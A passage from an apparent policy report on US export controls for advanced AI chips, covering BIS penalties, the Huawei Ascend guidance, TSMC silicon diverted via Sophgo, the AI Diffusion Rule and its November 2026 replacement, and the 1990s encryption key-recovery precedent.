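Bosch eventually reported its own violations. The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that prosecutors dropped the criminal case because of this disclosure and because Bosch cooperated and corrected its practices. Bosch also gave up $11.4 million in profits, part of which counts towards its civil penalty.

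### What a foreign company can lose

BIS can impose penalties of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. It imposed that maximum in February 2026 on Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking machines. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes 56 unlawful reexports to SMIC, a Chinese foundry on the Entity List. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) notes that the settlement also covered the company's South Korean subsidiary.

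| Company | Year of penalty | Unlawful sales | Civil penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | $1,105 million | $300 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Bosch | 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

A company with no US assets or business could refuse to pay a fine. Few companies in the advanced chip industry are in that position, and for a foundry, losing US supplies would be worse than a fine. The Seagate settlement includes a five-year denial order, which BIS suspended on condition that Seagate pays and completes its audits. If BIS activated the order, Seagate could not take part in any transaction involving regulated goods from the United States, and other companies could not supply it with those goods or service them. A similar order against TSMC would cut off spare parts, software and maintenance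 for many of its machines. Putting a foreign company on the Entity List has much the same effect, since its suppliers then need licences.

BIS would struggle to carry out such a threat against TSMC, because Nvidia, AMD and Apple depend on its plants. That gives TSMC some bargaining power over the size of any penalty, but hardly enough to openly ignore the rules.

Detecting violations takes longer than punishing them. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on 16 November, reported 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and an eighteen-fold rise in export penalties compared with the Biden years. According to the statement, the Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police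 that June. The criminal investigation was still open more than a year later.

### The Ascend guidance

In the Huawei cases, BIS acted against companies that sold to China. On 13 May 2025, it addressed companies that might buy Chinese accelerators, announcing that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days, BIS replaced this statement with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) also begins with such a warning.

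General Prohibition 10 forbids a person to deal in an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the regulations in connection with it. The prohibition covers buying, selling, financing, storing and servicing the item, and also using it. BIS argued that any chip in class 3A090 from a Chinese-headquartered designer was probably subject to the EAR by the technology route, the plant route or both. It then identified three points at which someone had probably needed a licence:

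- when the designer sent its files to the factory;
- when the factory sent the finished chips back to the designer or on to a seller;
- when a company with a footnote 1 or footnote 4 designation took part in any of this.

Unless BIS had granted the required licences, the chip was probably the product of a violation, and anyone who used it knowing this risked fines, loss of export privileges or prison. The guidance listed the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. BIS advised prospective users to check with their suppliers that it had granted the licences, and said it would not act against people who obtained a chip only to analyse it.

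The change of wording matters legally because the first version declared every use of an Ascend chip unlawful, while the guidance sets up a presumption that a licence can rebut. The practical difference for a buyer is small, since Huawei is unlikely to have the licences. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concluded that BIS was in effect requiring a licence for any use of these chips. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) suggested that BIS was trying to get companies to make more careful checks voluntarily, under threat of enforcement.

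BIS's theory is weakest on knowledge. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so BIS could argue that every later buyer had the necessary knowledge because its guidance had announced a "high probability" of a violation behind each chip. A buyer could answer that a general notice proves nothing about the particular chip it bought. The penalties against Applied Materials and Bosch do not help to settle this, because both were for sales to listed companies rather than the use of a Chinese chip.

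China's commerce ministry objected that the measure was discriminatory and that the new wording had not changed its substance. On 21 May 2025 it warned that any organisation or person who carried out or helped carry out the US measures might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A data-centre company with business in both countries could therefore face legal trouble whether it used Ascend chips or refused them.

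Unlike a licence requirement, General Prohibition 10 can also apply to a chip that has already reached its owner and stays where it is. It applies only if the owner knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS could not use it to impose new duties on the owner of a lawfully sold chip.

### How TSMC's silicon reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but in autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die (a single piece of processed silicon) that TSMC had made. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to sources cited by the South China Morning Post. Claims Journal (2025) reports that TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Huawei said TSMC had made it no chips since the 2020 rules took effect, according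 to PhoneArena. The United States put Sophgo on its blacklist in January 2025.

Lennart Heim, then at the US research institute RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of the matching design, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* gives a lower figure of enough silicon for around a million processors with two dies each. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Even on the lower figure, one intermediary had supplied enough silicon for about five years of production at that rate.

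The usual threats did not prevent this, because they only work on a company that knows who its customer is. The Huawei provision applies only if the seller knows that Huawei is involved, and a foundry sees only a design file and a purchase order. The advanced computing provision might have required a licence for such a die even if Sophgo had been the real customer, but only if TSMC had recognised what it was making. TSMC has told investors that it cannot guarantee that its chips stay out of the wrong hands.

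In April 2025 two sources told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the resulting investigation. Since a penalty can be at most twice the value of the transactions, that figure implies unlawful sales of at least $500 million. No settlement has become public since, and TSMC has so far paid less over the largest known failure of the rule than Bosch paid over its sensors.

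By then, BIS had changed the rules that let the failure happen. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* connects the foundry presumption of January 2025 directly to the diversion of TSMC's chips. But when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some companies could not tell whether the foundry rule still applied in full. In August 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China was still asking BIS to confirm that it did, and warned that foundries might be sending unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

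The November 2026 rule removed that doubt by tightening the presumption, and TSMC reacted within a day. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company told staff to halt affected Chinese orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. These customers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. TSMC also began checking customers' parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes more closely, including for orders from subsidiaries in Europe, Japan and the United States. Samsung also reportedly suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

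According to a source with direct knowledge cited in the same report, some Chinese designers of AI chips had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, six years after TSMC stopped serving Huawei. This access may have been lawful, because until then TSMC could itself verify that a design fell below the US limits. New intermediaries also remain possible. BIS wrote a rule to cover companies at least half owned by listed firms, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

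### Chips made in China

Production inside China is harder for BIS to influence. SMIC, which makes Ascend chips for Huawei, has been on the Entity List since December 2020, and Huawei since 2019. BIS has already used its main sanction against both, so neither has much to gain by obeying a further rule. According to BIS, Chinese companies probably violate US regulations each time they design, make and deliver an advanced accelerator without a licence, and they continue to do so.

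The remaining pressure comes from supply, because SMIC still wants foreign machines and parts and BIS can punish the companies that sell them. This slows production but has not stopped it. In the Applied Materials case, $126 million of equipment from a leading US supplier reached SMIC unlawfully. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. This planned output is well above what Kessler described for 2025.

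Companies abroad would probably be divided in the same way over a US requirement to build a licence-enforcing feature into every accelerator. TSMC and Samsung would have strong reasons to refuse a design without the feature, as long as they could recognise it as an accelerator. SMIC would have almost no reason to refuse, so buyers who wanted unrestricted chips could turn to SMIC.

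## The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement, 2025–2026

The Huawei provisions work only when a seller knows who its customer is. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader rule that required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to anyone, in any country. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is the nearest the United States has come to licensing AI chips everywhere. BIS never enforced it, and in November 2026 replaced it with a narrower licence requirement and a new control on data centres.

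### A licence for every destination

Earlier chip controls tried to keep even small numbers of chips away from China and dozens of other countries, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule targeted large clusters. BIS argued that clusters anywhere could train dangerous models, that thieves could steal those models, and that Chinese companies were already buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It also had a practical reason to cover low-risk buyers, since a global licence requirement would "enable BIS to impose conditions that reduce the overall risk".

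The requirement applied to chips in 3A090.a and computers in 4A090.a, and its burden depended on the buyer's country. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partners, among them Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive chips in those places under a licence exception if they signed a certificate. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without BIS's permission, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the rule's threshold for the most advanced models. To use the exception, a German carmaker would have had to make these promises to BIS even for chips that had never been in the United States.

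BIS continued to presume it would refuse licences for China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. All other countries faced limits on quantity. A buyer there could get a modest number of chips each year without a licence. BIS would presume approval for larger orders until the country had used up its allocation for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse them. It could double the allocation of a country whose government gave security assurances.

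Companies could avoid the national allocation by becoming a "validated end user", a data-centre operator that BIS had approved in advance. Validated end users from outside the favoured group needed approval for each country and had a separate limit in each, which rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set this limit about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to need. The table converts these limits into H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

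| Limit for countries between the two extremes | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

Approved companies from the favoured group could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the group and no more than 7% in any one country there. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

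### What approved data centres had to do

An approved company got far more chips than the national allocation allowed, and in return accepted a long list of duties, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in a supplement to part 748 of the EAR. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company also had to vet its staff, have an outside assessor certify the centre's cybersecurity every year, and show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese producers.

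The company had to account for its chips twice a year, site by site, including any it had lost, broken or sold. It had to protect them in transit, report thefts within 30 days and dispose of old chips in a way BIS could verify. It could not transfer chips to a Chinese company without permission.

Only one of these duties came close to regulating the chip itself. It required "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering, such as illicit modification". The duty fell on the data centre, not the chip's manufacturer, and the text does not require the mechanism to be on the chip, so a tamper-evident server might have been enough. Nothing in the list required a chip to report its location or to stop working when its owner lost approval. BIS had invited proposals for technical features on chips fifteen months earlier, but its worldwide rule did not require any.

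If a company broke its promises, BIS could withdraw its approval, refuse it more chips and impose the usual penalties. But the chips already installed would have kept running, which a licence-enforcing feature is meant to prevent.

### The objections

The favoured group included ten of the European Union's 27 members. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission objected in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU should be able to buy US chips "without limitations". It called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

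The excluded states also complained on their own behalf. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". This was a fair description, because a company that moved a large cluster from Germany to Poland would have been making a reexport under US law and might have needed a US licence.

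Poland raised the matter with the US ambassador on 15 January. According to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025), the American side agreed to further consultations. Polskie Radio (2025) gave Poland's limit as 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if the United States agreed to increase it, which matches the H100 conversion above.

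Polish experts disagreed about how much harm this would do. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, who concluded that second-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* forecasts no noticeable short-term effect but possible damage later to Poland's ability to develop advanced models. It notes that Israel, Greece and Portugal were in the same tier. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports concern elsewhere in Europe about the effect on plans to train models on public supercomputers.

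Chip makers stood to lose sales under the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia called it "sweeping overreach", and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, also protested, according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden’s AI chip sales restrictions*.

In their statements, the Europeans asked for better treatment under US law. They did not dispute that it could cover a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Warsaw, but this is weak evidence that they accepted US jurisdiction. With a new administration a week away, asking for better treatment was probably more useful than disputing jurisdiction.

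### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. One of its stated reasons was that the rule had damaged relations with the dozens of countries it put in a second tier. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS had not decided what the new system would look like.

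The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, but it left the text of the regulations unchanged. For the most powerful chips, the rule had moved an older licence requirement, covering companies outside China with Chinese parents, into the worldwide one. Exporters therefore became unsure whether those companies still needed a licence. BIS (2026) clarified this only a year later.

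In the meantime, BIS set conditions through individual licences, as it did for Humain and G42. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did the same for sales to China in January 2026. Its terms included independent laboratory testing of the chips and checks on customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The laboratory only confirms what the chips can do, and the manufacturer doesn't have to change them.

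### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the replacement on 16 November 2026, as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). Unusually, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Days before the announcement, news reports alleged that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under US investigation, had passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

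The new rule took effect three days later. It formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and the national allocations. BIS went back to the older country groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

In the five added countries, the exclusion for US-headquartered companies makes a data centre's ownership matter more than its location. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an approved US company could have put at most 7% of its AI computing power in Malaysia, but the new exclusion has no such cap. In this respect, the replacement is more generous to US cloud companies than the earlier rule, which the industry had called overreach.

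**Renting chips to Chinese companies.** A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the November rule narrows this position but doesn't entirely reverse it. BIS regulates the chips instead of the rental, through the licence requirement for data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

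The 758 H100s needed to exceed this threshold would fill about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. Fewer of the newer chips are needed. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, performs about 360,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,880,000. Four racks have a combined TPP of 11,520,000, which is under the threshold, and five exceed it. The threshold applies to the computing power available to the covered customers, so a centre with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company. But an operator can't avoid the control by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres that share work as a single system.

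This is a low threshold for a rule about advanced models. At 8-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP is 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Even at full speed, a cluster at the threshold would need more than two years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that the AI Diffusion Rule used to define the most advanced models. The new control therefore also covers clusters better suited to running a large model, or training a smaller one, than to training the most advanced models. BIS says it wants to restrict both training and running models. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

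The control covers later changes in how installed chips are used, even if the chips do not move. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold must also obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026 (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster describe BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements as "contestable assertions". An operator that began renting H100s to a Chinese company in 2024 could rely on BIS's own published opinions. If the chips, customer and use have not changed since, it is hard to identify an export, reexport or in-country transfer that would require a licence. It is also unclear how the 90-day duty fits with the exemption for recommender systems.

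The sanction may reflect this weakness. BIS threatens to restrict the operator's future supplies, which it can do without proving that past or continuing use broke the law. An operator that was still expanding would take this threat seriously, but one that had all the chips it wanted would have less reason to, and BIS could not switch off the chips it already had.

Lawyers and companies can raise these points in comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

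### A warning to governments

Under the rule, BIS will also monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider responding with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The AI Diffusion Rule had offered larger allocations to governments that gave assurances, while its successor relies more on punishment.

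The first reactions in Southeast Asia were cooperative. Singapore's ministries for digital development and trade said they were studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore was also in contact with the US authorities and affected companies, and that it did not condone firms using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was prepared, did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effect on investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested and found server racks without processors.

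On 13 November, before the announcement, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country and, if so, whether they had done so lawfully. Ang recorded no response from Brazil.

None of the four Southeast Asian governments publicly challenged the rule in these first days, unlike the Europeans in January 2025. They had just seen the Megaspeed allegations and a list of possible punishments, and their companies could still apply for licences. Their positions may harden if BIS is slow to grant those licences.

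### Jurisdiction without a worldwide licence

The November rule dropped the worldwide licence requirement but kept the worldwide destination scope of the direct product provision. The table shows how this affects an H100 shipped from Taiwan to a local company with no foreign parent and no Chinese customers.

| | October 2023 controls | AI Diffusion Rule, as written | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
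| Does the advanced computing provision cover a chip going to Germany, Poland or Malaysia? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Licence for Germany? | No | Yes, with an exception for buyers that sign a certificate | No |
| Licence for Poland? | No | Yes, except for small orders | No |
| Licence for Malaysia? | No | Yes, except for small orders | Yes |

BIS had a good reason to keep the worldwide scope, since a control on how people use a chip applies only if the chip is subject to the EAR. The new data-centre control can apply "wherever located" largely because BIS kept that scope.

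The loss of the licence requirement matters more to anyone who wants to require a feature on every chip. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, even a German buyer had to sign a certificate before it received its chips. BIS could have tried to add a condition to that certificate, such as a promise to run only firmware that checks for a valid licence. An ordinary German buyer does not have to sign anything for BIS under the November rule.

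BIS issued the last two rules quickly, which suggests that procedure would not much delay a return to the worldwide requirement. Its power to designate further countries is less suited to restoring that requirement, because BIS chose the first five for their diversion risk and could not easily claim the same risk for every country at once.

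## Encryption key recovery in the 1990s

None of the AI chip rules has required a manufacturer to build a control feature into its product. The US government came closer to that in the 1990s with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For two years, the government offered easier export terms under the EAR to companies that promised to make products with "key recovery", which let someone other than the user obtain the key and give it to the police.

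### The Clipper chip

The policy began in April 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which ran an encryption method from the National Security Agency (NSA). Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) recounts that the administration hoped companies would build the chip into their communication devices. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had a court order. People called this "key escrow" because the agencies received the keys in advance.

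No law required anyone to buy Clipper, and few people wanted it. More than 50,000 people responded to a petition against it, according to the privacy group EPIC. AT&T put the chip in a telephone security device. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

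Clipper also had a technical flaw. Each call began with a block of data that let investigators identify the chip and find its key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block looked valid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that only a 16-bit checksum protected this block. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that investigators could not decrypt. The episode is a warning for any design in which a chip stops unless it receives the right data, although a digital signature is far harder to forge than a 16-bit checksum.

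### The bargain of December 1996

After Clipper, the administration turned to export controls. American companies could then export ordinary encryption software only if its keys were at most 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find by trying every possible key. In October 1996 Vice-President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to key recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this as an attempt to influence companies' products through the export control process.

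The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the offer into law on 30 December. The bureau was the Commerce Department office that later became BIS. Its interim rule moved commercial encryption from the arms regulations to the EAR and required a licence for every destination except Canada. Exporters could avoid individual licences in three ways:

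| Product | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | A one-time review, in as little as seven working days |
| Product with keys of up to 56 bits and no key recovery | A one-time review, an approved plan for key recovery and a renewal every six months, until 31 December 1998 |
| Product with key recovery, at any strength | A one-time review and, in most cases, an approved keyholder |

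The second and third routes used a new licence exception, which excluded seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. Exporters of anything else had to apply for a licence, and Commerce decided each application separately.

A company that wanted the 56-bit terms had to send Commerce a letter from its senior management. The letter explained how the company would develop, produce or market products with key recovery, and set benchmarks and milestones. Commerce had 15 days to decide. Every six months the company had to report its progress, how many products it had shipped and to whom. It could lose the exception if it fell behind. After 1998 it could still service the products it had sold, and could apply for licences to sell more of them to existing customers.

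The rule set more specific requirements for the key-recovery products themselves. Their encryption functions had to be "inoperable until" officials with legal authority could recover the key without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The products also had to attach the keyholder's identity to their output, resist tampering and not work with other products whose recovery feature had been disabled. These requirements are probably the closest precedent in the EAR for a licence-enforcing feature. But a key-recovery product only had to meet its condition before it started working, whereas a chip with offline licensing would need permission repeatedly.

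Duties also continued after the sale. Keyholders had to be able to hand over a key within two hours of a valid government request. Their staff needed either a US security clearance or both a clean criminal record and a favourable credit check. A keyholder that broke these obligations violated the EAR. Companies could hold their own keys if Commerce was satisfied that the responsible unit was independent enough.

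The rule removed the de minimis limit for foreign products containing US encryption, so even a tiny amount of controlled US encryption brought a product under the EAR. Commerce could relax this for some mass-market software after a review. US encryption software also kept its American origin when foreign engineers mixed it with their own work. A German company that used a small American encryption component could therefore need US permission to sell its product in France. It could avoid this by writing the component itself without using controlled US technology. To make that harder, the rule forbade Americans to help foreigners develop such encryption unless they had a licence.

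The encryption controls rested on emergency powers because Congress had let the main export control statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expire in August 1994. President Clinton kept its provisions in effect "to the extent permitted by law" under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. *Executive Order 13026* (1996) cites the same act for the transfer of encryption controls to Commerce. The order also made the old statute's provisions on foreign availability inapplicable, so Commerce did not have to relax a control when buyers could get similar products elsewhere. Commerce issued the rule without the usual notice and comment because it said the rule involved military and foreign affairs.

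No court decided whether these powers allowed Commerce to demand a product feature. The government could also argue that key recovery was optional, since a company could leave it out and apply for a licence. The episode therefore helps show what Commerce did in the 1990s, but it is weak evidence of what the department can legally require under ECRA, the 2018 statute that replaced this arrangement.

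### Many promises, few products

At first the bargain seemed to work. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance for key recovery in October 1996, and it grew to more than fifty members. By February 1998 Commerce had approved 47 company plans and had five more pending, according to a speech by Under Secretary William Reinsch reproduced in *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey* (Young, 1998).

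The number of plans is a poor measure of how many companies meant to carry them out. Eight months into the policy, Commerce had approved 32 plans but cleared only three key-recovery products for the licence exception. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA belonged to the alliance, attacked the policy in the *New York Times* in September 1997. He later recalled that some members wanted to help and others just did not want to say no to the government.

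Companies could also get ordinary licences fairly easily. In the same speech, Reinsch reported that Commerce had approved 1,801 of the 2,076 encryption applications it received in 1997, worth $4.7 billion. In the 1998 fiscal year it denied only 13 of 1,753, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*. Exporters probably didn't apply when they expected a refusal, so these figures make the system look more lenient than it was. Still, a company could postpone key recovery for two years by submitting a letter and some progress reports.

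**Foreign competition** was the industry's main argument. A survey in December 1997 found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) counted 805 from 35 countries by May 1999, made or distributed by 512 foreign companies. At least 167 of them used encryption stronger than the 56-bit standard. An industry lobby group paid for part of the study, and the count does not show how many people bought the products.

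Commerce accepted the 1997 figure but disputed its importance, arguing that American companies dominated the world software market and generally had better encryption. Hoffman and colleagues found that American and foreign products were about equal in quality on average. Both agreed that foreign companies used the US controls in their advertising. A presidential advisory committee heard that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that every US encryption product had a back door. If so, the policy hurt sales even of American products without key recovery. Chip makers now raise a similar worry about tracking features.

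Cryptographers objected that key recovery would make everyone less secure. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues examined the government's requirements in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998). The group included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of modern public-key cryptography. In the first edition, from 1997, the group concluded that the systems would mean "substantial sacrifices in security" and much higher costs, and that building them was far beyond the field's experience. The two-hour rule, for example, required keyholders to guard enormous numbers of secrets while keeping all of them ready for quick release.

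This objection applies only partly to licence-enforcing chips. A body that signs permissions for chips needs to protect a few signing keys, and a thief who stole them could not read anyone's data. But the thief could keep smuggled chips running, and lawful chips might stop if the keys were lost.

**Other governments** did not support the policy enough for it to succeed. Key recovery could work internationally only if many countries accepted it, because few foreign buyers would want a product whose keys only the US government could obtain. In the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), France supported the American proposals, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them. Britain backed them at first, but drew back after Labour took office in 1997. The OECD's 1997 guidelines did not endorse key escrow. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography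 and Liberty 1999* (1999) treated them as an argument for liberalisation and for products that users wanted, while Commerce claimed that they allowed for a global system of key management. In October 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow and warned that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute to find out which of these pressures mattered most. They concluded that the industry's fear of losing foreign markets was decisive. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the government's working group on encryption, called industry "the biggest factor". A former technical director at the NSA disagreed and gave more weight to court rulings and public anger. The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but McConnell was well placed to know, and the timing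 fits his account, since the policy lost momentum after the OECD and the Commission declined to support it.

The industry may have exaggerated when it claimed that foreigners would never buy products with key escrow. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody looked closely at this claim. He suggested that the keys to a product sold in Turkey could have stayed in Turkey, under the control of Turkish courts. Commerce's rule did allow keyholders outside the United States if Commerce approved them. Other countries might accept a chip mandate more readily if they shared control over the permissions in this way.

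### Code as speech

While companies lobbied, three people challenged the encryption controls in court under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Daniel Bernstein had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a freely exportable mathematical function into an encryption method. He sued the State Department in 1995 after failing for years to get permission to publish it. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech. She later held that both the arms regulations and the new Commerce rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint" because they required people to get a licence before speaking.

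An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein's victory left no binding appeals precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to publish encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. Under the 1996 rule, he could export source code printed in a book but needed a licence to put the same code on the internet. A trial judge ruled for the government in 1998. In April 2000 a different appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also held that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back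 to the trial judge because the rules had changed. In the third case, a judge in Washington dismissed Phil Karn's challenge over a disk of source code that had already appeared in a book.

These decisions would probably give little protection to an accelerator's firmware. A chip maker delivers firmware as machine code, which people rarely read, inside a product that customers buy for what it does. An export rule could require the firmware to check for a licence without stopping anyone from publishing ideas about chips. Another appeals court reasoned similarly in 2001, when it upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did.

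Nvidia might do better to argue that the government was forcing it to speak by making it write and sign code. Apple argued this in 2016 when the FBI wanted help to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court ruled. A foreign chip designer probably could not use this argument, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Researchers would have the strongest case if the government required a licence to publish source code showing how to disable the feature, because their situation would be much like Bernstein's.

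### The retreat of 1998 to 2000

By the summer of 1998 the 56-bit offer was losing its value. In July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had sponsored Bernstein's lawsuit, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours using a machine costing less than $250,000.

In September 1998, Commerce opened exports of strong encryption to banks and financial institutions in 45 countries. On 31 December, the day the two-year period ended, it dropped the requirement for a key-recovery plan. Companies kept the right to export 56-bit products without key recovery, which they would have lost under the original bargain.

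In January 2000 Commerce stopped trying to shape products and switched to three milder controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists these as a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sensitive buyers such as foreign governments. The key-recovery exception stayed in the regulations until the Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) removed it as obsolete. The same rule removed the criterion that products be inoperable until officials could recover the key.

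### Why accelerators are different

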